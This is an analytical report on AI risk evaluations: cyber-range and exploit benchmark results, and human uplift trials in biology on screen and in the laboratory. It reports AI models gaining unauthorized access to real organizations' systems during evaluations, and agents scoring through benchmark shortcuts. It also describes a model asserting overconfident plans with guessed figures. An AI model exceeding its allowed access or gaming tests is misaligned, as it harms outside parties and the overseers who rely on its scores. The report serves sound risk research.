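An intruder with one exploit may still be far from their goal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studies longer attacks on *cyber ranges*, practice networks with planted weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. A model must find and combine several of these weaknesses to reach a set goal, such as copying data or disrupting equipment.

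The institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on three ranges, and Anthropic published its conclusions in the June card.

| Range | What it imitates | Mythos 5 | Best result by any model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | The same, with Mythos Preview at a similar level |
| Doing Life | A similar network with basic defenses | Reached step 21 of 23 | Step 21 of 23 |
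| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Reached two of seven milestones | Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

Mythos 5 was clearly better than Mythos Preview at exploiting Firefox, but no better on the ranges. On Doing Life, it reached step 21 more consistently than any other model, while Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. Finding a way through a network involves planning, keeping track of what has failed and choosing which machine to try next. Once a model is good enough at writing exploits, further skill at writing them may add little.

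There were too few attempts for firm rankings. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 26% to 88% for six successes in ten attempts, and 7% to 65% for three in ten. The institute drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems. It judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them, and that letting the model do more work per attempt would probably improve its results.

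### Weakened targets and missing defenders

The Firefox test leaves out several of the browser's defenses. The most important is the process sandbox, which stops an intruder who has broken into one part of the browser from reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic called the two exploits by Opus 4.6 "crude" for this reason and said the complete browser would have stopped them. A real attacker would need at least one more flaw to get past the sandbox. The later scores of 88.4% and 98.0% come from a similarly weakened target.

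ExploitGym's standard setting also turns off some defenses, while ExploitBench leaves them on. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 54% of runs on ExploitBench (222 of 410), compared with 98% in the Firefox test. Some of that difference must come from the different software, so the comparison is only a rough measure of how much the missing defenses matter. A full exploit on ExploitBench gives control of only one browser tab.

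The cyber ranges record signs of an intrusion, but no defenders act on them. In a real company, someone might disconnect a machine or change the passwords halfway through an attack, and the model would have to adapt or start again. The institute also gives the model its starting point and objective. A result on a range therefore shows whether a model can cross an undefended network, which is easier than attacking one with an alert security team.

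### Answers within reach and faulty scores

Most exploit benchmarks use flaws that are already fixed, so information about them is often public. By early March, Mozilla had fixed most of the flaws that Opus 4.6 had reported, and Anthropic had published an account of how the model developed one of its exploits. Mythos 5.1 has training data up to June, so part of its improvement over Mythos 5 in the Firefox test could come from training on information about the flaws, although the ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz results suggest that it also improved at exploitation in general.

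Some evidence suggests that models don't simply copy published exploits. For one flaw in ExploitBench, the public exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. One of the benchmark's creators said he had discussed the same approach with an expert and dismissed it as too complex.

A stronger safeguard is to use only flaws that became known after the models' training data ended. Cheng and colleagues did this with 12 flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money. Each model had eight tries per contract to find the flaw and steal the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12. It took $35 million in simulated money, and the next best model took about $20 million. If one or two contracts hold most of the money, the dollar totals exaggerate the difference in skill, so the number of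 contracts exploited is the better measure.

A model with tools can also find an answer during the test itself. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of AI agents at work on 15 benchmarks in areas such as software repair and web research. They looked for cases where the test left a shortcut open, the agent's result benefited from it and the score then overstated the agent's ability. They define the size of the error as

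G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. ("Exploit" here means taking advantage of the test, not of a software flaw.) In the five cases where they could compare the two, G was between 0.45 and 1.00. With G = 1.00, the whole score was an error: one benchmark had given full marks for an empty submission.

Shao and colleagues found misleading scores in 67% of the records from a science benchmark, where agents mostly looked up the paper that contained the solution, but found none in several other benchmarks. Five of the samples contained only records that already looked suspicious, so their rates don't describe those benchmarks as a whole. None of the 15 benchmarks is dedicated to cybersecurity, but the software tests had similar weaknesses. In one, an agent could find the official fix in the project's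 public history.

ExploitGym shows a related problem with cyber scores, since a model can capture the secret without using the flaw that the task is about. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 36 and 15. Counting every capture would understate the difference between the models, making Mythos Preview look about six times as successful as Opus 4.6 instead of about ten. The extra captures are still relevant for estimating danger, because the model did break in.

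A language model judges which flaw an exploit used, and in Anthropic's September results each model judged its own work. ExploitGym had checked this kind of judging against expert reviews. A biased judge could affect which captured secrets count, but not whether a secret was captured.

### People with models, and real attacks

None of the tests above is a controlled trial of uplift, because the model always works alone. This is a smaller drawback than in biology, because attacking software doesn't require manual skill or laboratory experience. If a model can write a complete exploit by itself, a beginner may be able to get one just by asking, but would still have to choose a target, get into its network and avoid being caught. A test that supplies the starting point doesn't measure those steps.

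A model that fails alone may still be useful to an expert. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of Firefox but rarely finished the exploit, and an experienced attacker might be able to complete the rest. Repeated tries also raise the chance of success. At 8.8% per try, twenty independent tries would have an 84% chance of at least one success.

The Firefox search gives some idea of what experts can do with a model. Opus 4.6 found more security flaws in February 2026 than all sources combined reported in any month of 2025. But no comparison group of researchers spent the same two weeks and money without the model, so nobody can say how much of the result was uplift.

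A model's capabilities also differ from what most people can get it to do. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards, while the safeguards on Fable 5 flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs. The company concludes that Fable 5 provides no cyber uplift relative to Opus 4.8, using "uplift" to compare two models. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

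Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cyber evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

Criminals could combine automated tools with cheap open models to attack systems. If that made their attacks faster or cheaper, it would be uplift in the ordinary sense, even if the attacks were not novel. Measuring the uplift would require comparing these criminals with similar attackers who had no model.

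Success rates on the hardest exploit tests would miss much of the harm from a model that makes easy attacks cheap enough to try on everyone. Attackers don't need a model that can break into a fully updated browser if many organizations haven't installed last year's security patches.

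## Trials with people: help on screen and help in the laboratory

In cybersecurity, a model can often do the whole job on a computer, so a beginner may only have to ask. Laboratory work also needs a person's hands, so inferring risk from a test score in biology depends heavily on the fourth premise, that what works for the model will work for a person using it. Two studies published in 2026 tested this premise with largely the same generation of models, from mid-2025. In one, novices answered questions and solved problems on a screen, and using models more than tripled their accuracy. In the other, novices worked in a laboratory, and those with models were no more likely to complete the main set of tasks than those without.

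### Plans that nobody carried out

In the first controlled trials, participants only had to produce a written plan. In 2024, Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with written tasks about creating a biological threat. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students with some training in biology. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

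In the same year, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest at RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a hypothetical attack. Plans made with one language model scored slightly lower than plans made with the internet alone, and plans made with another scored slightly higher. The participants used public versions of the models and had trouble with refusals, so the results partly reflect the models' safeguards.

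Both studies are weak evidence about practical help, because graders had to judge the plans as text. The models are also several generations old.

### Novices at a screen

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices. Ten of them, mostly from subjects such as English, film and sociology, answered questions from six tests over two months, alternating between using only the internet and using models as well. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long computational task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with models could switch between several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4.

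Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The table shows average scores, as a percentage of the maximum, for three tasks where the models helped a great deal and for the one set where they did not help.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
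| DNA design, from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), people with no training in biology who used models scored higher than expert virologists, who averaged about 22%. The novices also beat experts on the human pathogen test, by 41.3% to 31.0%, but scored lower on the molecular biology test, with 25.3% against the experts' 32.5%. Having much more time per question gave the novices an advantage. The experts also worked without models, so these results don't show that a novice with a model is as good as an expert with one.

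People with models scored higher on most tests as the session went on, while the scores of people with only the internet hardly changed. A trial that gives participants ten minutes with a chatbot could therefore underestimate what they would achieve in an afternoon.

Long-Form Virology, a six-part design task, was the exception. Zhang and colleagues think the models didn't help because both groups had been given the published paper behind the task, so nobody needed a model to find it. They also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the participants' version. Only 15 people did the task, so a difference of five points could easily be chance, and the result doesn't show that models were useless for it.

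The seven successes also hide a failure, because neither group scored anything on ABC-Bench's sensitive design task.

### What "4.16 times" means

Zhang and colleagues say in their summary that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models were about 3.4 times as accurate.

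An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. To be 4.16 times as accurate, the novices would have needed an accuracy of almost 21%. The error is fairly small here because the novices got so few answers right without models.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, repeats the mistake. It describes novices with models as "4.16 times more accurate" and presents this figure alongside the results of laboratory trials, which usually report ratios of success rates.

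The 5% and 17% are adjusted estimates, not simple averages, and the raw scores in the table are mostly higher. The estimates also rest on only ten participants, who supplied all the answers to the six question-and-answer tests. Most were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this gave them little reason to cheat by using a model when they weren't supposed to. It also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no model, which could exaggerate the benefit of having one. Still, lack of effort is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference on the VCT, especially as models can do well on that test without human help.

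Safeguards didn't seem to hinder participants much. Almost 90% of those with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, though that figure includes everyone who didn't mention a problem.

### When the model does better alone

On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using several models. It scored 49.2% in molecular biology, compared with the novices' 25.3%, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with their 42.2%. A developer who assumed that novices would do as well as the models they used would have greatly overestimated the uplift.

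These novices scored lower than the model, but they could have matched it by pasting in each question and copying the answer. The model's score is therefore a reasonable estimate of what people could achieve on such tests if they relied on it completely. They couldn't use the same shortcut for a task that requires manual skill.

There were two exceptions. On the human pathogen test, the novices scored 41.3%, almost the same as the average for models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, the general test, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. This is weak evidence that people added something, because 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers out of 18, and a few participants had found the test's questions online.

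### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial with 153 novices that METR describes. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a subject related to biology, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use models as well. Both groups could work in the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

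The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues chose them for their high scores on tests such as ProtocolQA and the VCT, and used versions without the usual safety filters. Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour class on using language models.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

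The trial had five tasks, all using harmless material. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) formed a core series that resembles the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, published the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 of 76 (78%) | 63 of 77 (82%) | 1.05 |
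| Growing human cells | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 of 76 (18%) | 12 of 77 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 of 76 (12%) | 14 of 77 (18%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 5 of 76 (7%) | 8 of 77 (10%) | 1.58 |
| **All three core tasks** | **5 of 76 (6.6%)** | **4 of 77 (5.2%)** | **0.79** |

The last row is the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began. The group with models did slightly worse on it, although it did better on two of the three core tasks. This can happen because the main outcome counts only people who succeeded at everything. In the group with models, 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. In the other group, nine produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. With so few successes, the number who did both depends heavily on luck.

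The clearest benefit was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Of those with models, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. If models made no difference, a lead this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and a lead that large would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. That result is suggestive, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance.

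Even the nine people who completed the core sequence had not made a virus from scratch. The laboratory was already equipped and stocked, and participants did the three tasks without having to use the product of one in the next.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. When a difference isn't significant, the treatment may have no effect, or it may have an effect that the trial was too small to detect.

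For the core sequence, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The estimated ratio was 0.79, a slight disadvantage for the 77 people with models. Two more successes among them would have raised it to 1.18, a slight advantage.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had planned for. They expected about 19% of people to complete the core sequence without models and 40% with them. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% *power*, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the difference as statistically significant. But the actual success rate in the internet-only group was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would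 have raised the success rate to about 12%.

The result still rules out a large effect. The confidence interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better, so an improvement of about 20 points, which the researchers had planned for, is very unlikely. An increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.5%, the top of that range, would leave the vast majority of novices failing but about double the number who succeed.

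### Getting further without finishing

To learn more from so few successes, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

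This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it requires more assumptions than the main result, including that the effect on one task is evidence about the effect on the others. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had completed the core sequence.

People with models also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided the four tasks after the liquid-handling exercise into 22 steps. For 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the group with models than in the group without. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17 steps.

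The score of 21 to 1 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a group that starts well will usually stay ahead. An analysis that treated each person's progress as a single result put the probability that models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The researchers had also registered one intermediate milestone for each of these four tasks in advance. The group with models did better on three of the four milestones, but none of the differences was significant.

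Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. That's plausible for someone who has a year instead of eight weeks, but the trial couldn't test it, and more time may not be enough to overcome the difficulties of the later steps.

### Comparing the two studies

The 4.16 from the on-screen study and the 1.42 from the laboratory are not directly comparable, because only the first is an odds ratio. As a ratio of success rates, the on-screen result is about 3.4. If accuracy without models was 5%, its confidence interval becomes roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps the laboratory interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

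Some of this difference comes from the baselines. Because 55% of people can grow cells without a model, even perfect help can't multiply the success rate by more than 1.8, whereas it could multiply a 5% rate of correct answers by 20. Odds ratios don't have this ceiling, but the odds ratio for growing cells is also about 1.8, well below 4.16. The two studies are much closer in percentage points, since models raised success at growing cells by about 14 points and overall accuracy on screen by about 12.

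The participants' backgrounds also differed: most of the people who answered questions for Zhang and colleagues had studied the humanities or social sciences, while half of those in the laboratory were studying a biology-related subject. The laboratory group may have needed less help to understand what they read online, which would leave less for a model to add.

The studies also defined success differently. Participants on screen usually had to answer one question correctly, while those in the laboratory had to get every important step right, often over several days. In the laboratory, a model that helped with nine steps out of ten might not change the outcome.

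For these reasons, the two studies can't show how much of the difference comes from laboratory work itself. They still show that the fourth premise is unreliable, because models from the same generation helped novices score above experts on virology questions but gave novices in a laboratory a modest advantage at best.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial had a more favorable result. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it, a task that takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1, an older model than those in the other two studies.

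Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Nearly all of that difference arose on the second day. All five people with o1 completed the first day's work, and three of them completed the second day's. Four of the people without it completed the first day's work, and one of them completed the second day's. Everyone who reached the third day succeeded. If o1 made no difference, its users would still have a lead at least this large by chance about one time in four.

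The results of the second attempt are unclear. The paper describes one more success in each group, which would make two of five in the internet-only group and four of five in the group with the model. But it gives the internet-only total as three of five. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the internet-only group had help beyond the internet.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to measure uplift well, and recommended tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Such tasks work well if models make a dramatic difference, but they can easily miss a modest one. In the larger trial, the core sequence was so hard that few people in either group completed it, which left only nine successes to compare. Both teams suggest measuring intermediate steps, which is a partial solution.

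### Trials with experts

Developers have also run trials with people who already know biology. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes asking biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had up to 16 hours. The marking scheme included 18 critical points, and a mistake on any one of them would make the procedure fail.

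The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. They also scored significantly higher than six biologists who had only the internet, averaging 64% compared with 37%. So models can help experts write better protocols, but even the best protocol had two critical mistakes.

Anthropic would have considered an average of fewer than 1.8 critical mistakes notable, but most of the protocols might still not work at that average. If each of the 18 points had the same independent chance of being wrong, about 85% of protocols would have at least one critical mistake at an average of 1.8, and more than 99% would at the actual average of 4.3. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

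Comparisons between models are uncertain with groups this small. In an earlier trial, ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical mistakes, fewer than the group that later used its successor, Opus 4.6. The earlier group may have done better because it could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, or the difference may be due to chance.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself. They averaged 4.0 critical mistakes, and all five scored at least as well as the typical biologist using the model. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, people using the model didn't clearly do better than the model alone, although this time the people were trained biologists.

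In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they considered the results similar to those with earlier models. Since all ten participants had the model, the trial shows how good the assisted plans were, but not how much worse they would have been without it.

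Reflection AI ran a small planning trial in which some novices used its November 2026 model, Beam, and others used Kimi K3, another open model. The Beam group had a lower top score and fewer plans that scored any points. This suggests that releasing Beam would add little to the help people could already get from Kimi K3. The trial doesn't show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone, or whether any of the plans would work.

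### No public laboratory trial of newer models

As of early December 2026, no laboratory trial of models released in 2026 appears to have been published. Reflection AI is in the early stages of running one, and Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial as models improve. There also appears to be no controlled laboratory trial with experienced biologists, who could ask a model better questions and would be more likely to notice its wrong answers.

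The best laboratory evidence is therefore about novices and the models of summer 2025, and a repeat could easily turn out differently. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that the models in the 2025 trial often gave participants incorrect advice and that newer models' advice is more accurate.

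## Why good answers did not become laboratory success

In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, nearly everyone failed the core tasks, and people with models failed about as often as people without them. The similar failure rates may be partly due to chance, because so few people succeeded. An obstacle that both groups faced, such as a lack of hands-on practice, can explain why nearly everyone failed, but it explains the similar rates only if models couldn't help people past it. Wrong advice from the models could explain why they gave no advantage, but not why the internet-only group did so badly.

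### Skill that documents leave out

Long before language models, researchers who studied science and weapons programs argued that written instructions are rarely enough. The sociologist Harry Collins followed scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. He recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* that nobody could make one work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar case. A Moscow group measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing once set vibrating, and Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat the measurement, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge.

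Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense researcher at George Mason University, applied Collins's work to biological weapons in a 2014 book. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) review the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* and describe the two kinds of tacit knowledge it takes from Collins. The first kind could be put into words, but people need direct contact to discover what they have left unsaid. The second is too complex or too unconscious to put into words, and people have to work together for a long time to pass it on.

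In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she draws on interviews with former weapons scientists to describe a Soviet institute that received a sample and 400 pages of documents about a weapon developed elsewhere in the same program. Its staff tried for two years to produce the weapon and failed. The original developers then came to help, but the work took another three years and resulted in a different product.

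Kathleen Vogel, who also studies weapons programs, found that even a leading laboratory that synthesized a virus didn't rely on written protocols alone (reported in Tucker, 2011). Tucker adds that some tacit knowledge is communal, held by a team of specialists, which makes it especially hard to move to another laboratory.

These cases are good evidence that documents can be insufficient even for trained scientists, but weaker evidence about AI models. A novice can describe a failed experiment to a model and ask what went wrong, which the Soviet institute couldn't do with its 400 pages. The Soviet program also suffered from rigid planning, shortages and secrecy, which may account for part of the delay. And its staff were trying to produce a weapon, which is far harder than any task in the novice trial.

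Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI changes much. George Mason University (2024) summarizes her view that new tools create their own problems, which take new expertise to solve.

### The argument that words are enough

The opposing view also predates language models. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes an earlier claim that synthetic biology would make biology easier to engineer and so remove the need for tacit knowledge.

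In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) break technical success into elements that a language model can describe in words, and conclude that safety assessments should stop treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main example is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who used the internet to teach himself to make a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the cell and virus work at issue. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. The Belfer Center, a policy research center at Harvard, likewise writes that models can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience.

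The bomb-maker's case shows that one determined person learned a difficult procedure without a teacher, but not how often such attempts succeed, because people who try and give up seldom leave a record. Living cells are also less predictable than chemicals. Brent and McKelvey judged the three models' guidance without anyone carrying it out in a laboratory, so their test has the same weakness as other tests that grade protocols as text.

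Part of the dispute is about what counts as tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only while people can't easily express it, so by their definition anything a model can explain is no longer tacit. But an explanation may not be enough to act on. A beginner told to "knead until the dough is elastic" still has to find out what elastic dough feels like.

### How novices learned to grow cells

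Growing human cells was supposed to be a good example of tacit skill. People have to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Ouagrham-Gormley cites this judgment as an example of knowledge people can't put into words, and doubts a machine could make it.

Yet more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a mentor. Hong and colleagues write that this was much better than anticipated and challenges the assumption that the task would be difficult. It looks less surprising given that, when planning the study, they had assumed a 53% success rate without models, and the actual rate was 55%. Their assumptions about assembling DNA, known as cloning, were much further off. They had assumed success rates of 58.5% without models and 85.5% with them, but fewer than one in five people succeeded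 in either group.

The result is evidence against the claim that people have to learn tacit skills from someone who already has them. Growing cells may still take tacit skill, since those who succeeded typically needed three or four attempts and could have acquired it through practice. Neither group had a mentor, so the trial can't show how much faster people would have learned with one.

Both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how an experienced person moves and what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. The ranking supports the view that written advice leaves something out, but it also suggests that people can pick up some of it without meeting an expert. YouTube may not have helped people with models more than all the models combined, though, because they could divide their votes among products from three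 companies, and they used models more than any single website.

Models seemed to help most with growing cells, and cloning was the only task on which the group with models did worse. If models failed to help because they couldn't convey practical skill, they should have helped least with growing cells and most with cloning, which depends heavily on choosing the right DNA sequences. The individual differences are too uncertain to prove much, but they don't support the tacit knowledge explanation.

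### Wrong advice about cloning

Participants' conversations with the models suggest a simpler reason. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For cloning, they had to analyze DNA sequences and recommend specific pieces and materials, and they often got these wrong. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet-only group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

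This was a failure of production. Participants request materials by submitting a written list before they do any laboratory work. If the list is wrong, laboratory skill can't rescue the experiment. The models helped participants write the list faster but did not make it more accurate.

Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their high scores on benchmark questions about planning cloning experiments, yet the models gave poor advice to people who were planning one. The trial therefore contains its own example of a recognition-production gap, although the benchmark did not perfectly match the laboratory task, and some of the difference may come from how participants phrased their questions. Models of the same generation had also helped novices design DNA on screen, so success at another production task did not guarantee success at this one either.

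Participants seem to have noticed the problem. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' limitations rather than to the difficulty of the work. Some of the difference may have arisen because people who had never used a model in the laboratory had not experienced its shortcomings there.

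Wrong advice can't explain all of the failures, because the internet-only group also struggled to request the right materials, and both groups did poorly at producing a virus.

### Asking the question and doubting the answer

Perhaps the models could have provided more information than the novices obtained from them. Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 messages a day, but their total use over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

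A photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem, but 40% of these participants reportedly never uploaded an image. This often-cited figure may be too high, because it leaves out images sent to Claude. The researchers couldn't export Claude's files, and Claude accounted for about a quarter of all use.

It is also very uncertain whether people who used the models more did better, although a frequently repeated finding is that they did not. Hong and colleagues tested this only for growing cells. Participants whose use was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of success, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could have been somewhat harmful, useless or very helpful. The comparison would be hard to interpret even with more data, because people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help.

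People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning, which involves completing visual patterns, had 1.9 times the odds of successfully growing cells. Earlier experience with biology or language models made no clear difference. But the trial excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, so its results are little evidence of whether expertise would have helped.

A model that answers biology benchmark questions well will probably be less useful to a novice in a laboratory, because specialists write those questions in the right technical terms and include the details that matter. A novice first has to notice that something has gone wrong, then work out which details to mention. Someone who tells a model that "the bread came out bad" will get a less useful answer than someone who reports that the dough didn't rise although the yeast was fresh. The novice also has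 to decide whether to believe the answer, and someone who has never used the materials will have trouble telling a wrong list of them from a right one.

### Tests with a stronger model

Anthropic's September 2026 system card includes later tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 with people who had very different amounts of expertise. Participants only made plans, so the tests are no evidence about laboratory work, but they show how people handle a model's mistakes.

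The model tended to start with an optimistic plan and assure users that practical obstacles wouldn't be a problem, but it readily revised the plan when challenged. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Anthropic adds that these problems may be worse in the helpful-only version that most participants used than in the released model.

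Wrong answers and inexperienced users partly overlap as explanations, because a mistake that delays an expert by a minute may delay a novice by a month.

Anthropic's own science fellows had a similar experience when they red teamed a model for the first time. The model contributed a great deal to their designs, and its output included objections to weak ideas, but the fellows needed their expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. Graders rated their plans only marginally feasible.

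A defensive exercise had a more impressive result. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The plant disease experts' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the microbiologists' teams beat one of the experts' teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model.

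The "generalists" were still trained biologists working with an expert in AI, so they had far more knowledge and help than an undergraduate alone in a laboratory. With only five teams, one unusually good or bad plan could change the comparison. Every team used the model, so nobody knows how close the generalists would have come without it. Even so, the exercise suggests that a model can make up for missing knowledge of a neighboring specialty when its user knows enough to question it. The specialists' remaining advantage also came from knowing enough to question the model, since they noticed a technical tradeoff it had missed.

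Experts disagreed about how much the model helped them. They rated it on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, for saving them meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. These ratings are opinions about usefulness, which can differ from actual uplift. The range of the chemists' ratings may reflect their different scenarios and ways of working as much as the model's ability.

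### What better models and more practice would change

Wrong advice is the most likely of these problems to fade, since newer models already give more accurate answers. But the September tests suggest that mistakes will remain for some time. People may also check a model less carefully once it is usually right.

Inexperience with models should fade as well, because people learn from daily use what to ask and what to include. Inexperience with biology is harder to overcome. People need to know the subject to recognize a wrong answer, and a general course on using language models, like the four-hour one in the trial, doesn't teach it. Inexperience with biology would matter less if the model made fewer mistakes.

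Better text won't replace hands-on practice. Good advice may reduce the number of failed attempts, but each attempt still takes time, and a better model doesn't make cells grow faster. The communal knowledge that Tucker describes would be even harder to replace, because a large project needs not only correct answers but also people who can work together.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the laboratory and on-screen trials, concludes that knowledge barriers are falling faster than physical ones. That is a reasonable reading of the overall results, but it understates how much of the trouble in the laboratory came from a lack of knowledge. If better advice had corrected the materials lists, more people might have succeeded at cloning without better manual skill.

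### Whose uplift matters

If people with some expertise get more out of a model, a trial with novices may be testing the wrong group. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in an account of an expert meeting, distinguishes between the risk that dangerous abilities spread to more people (diffusion) and the risk that capable people become more capable (amplification). Novice trials measure only diffusion.

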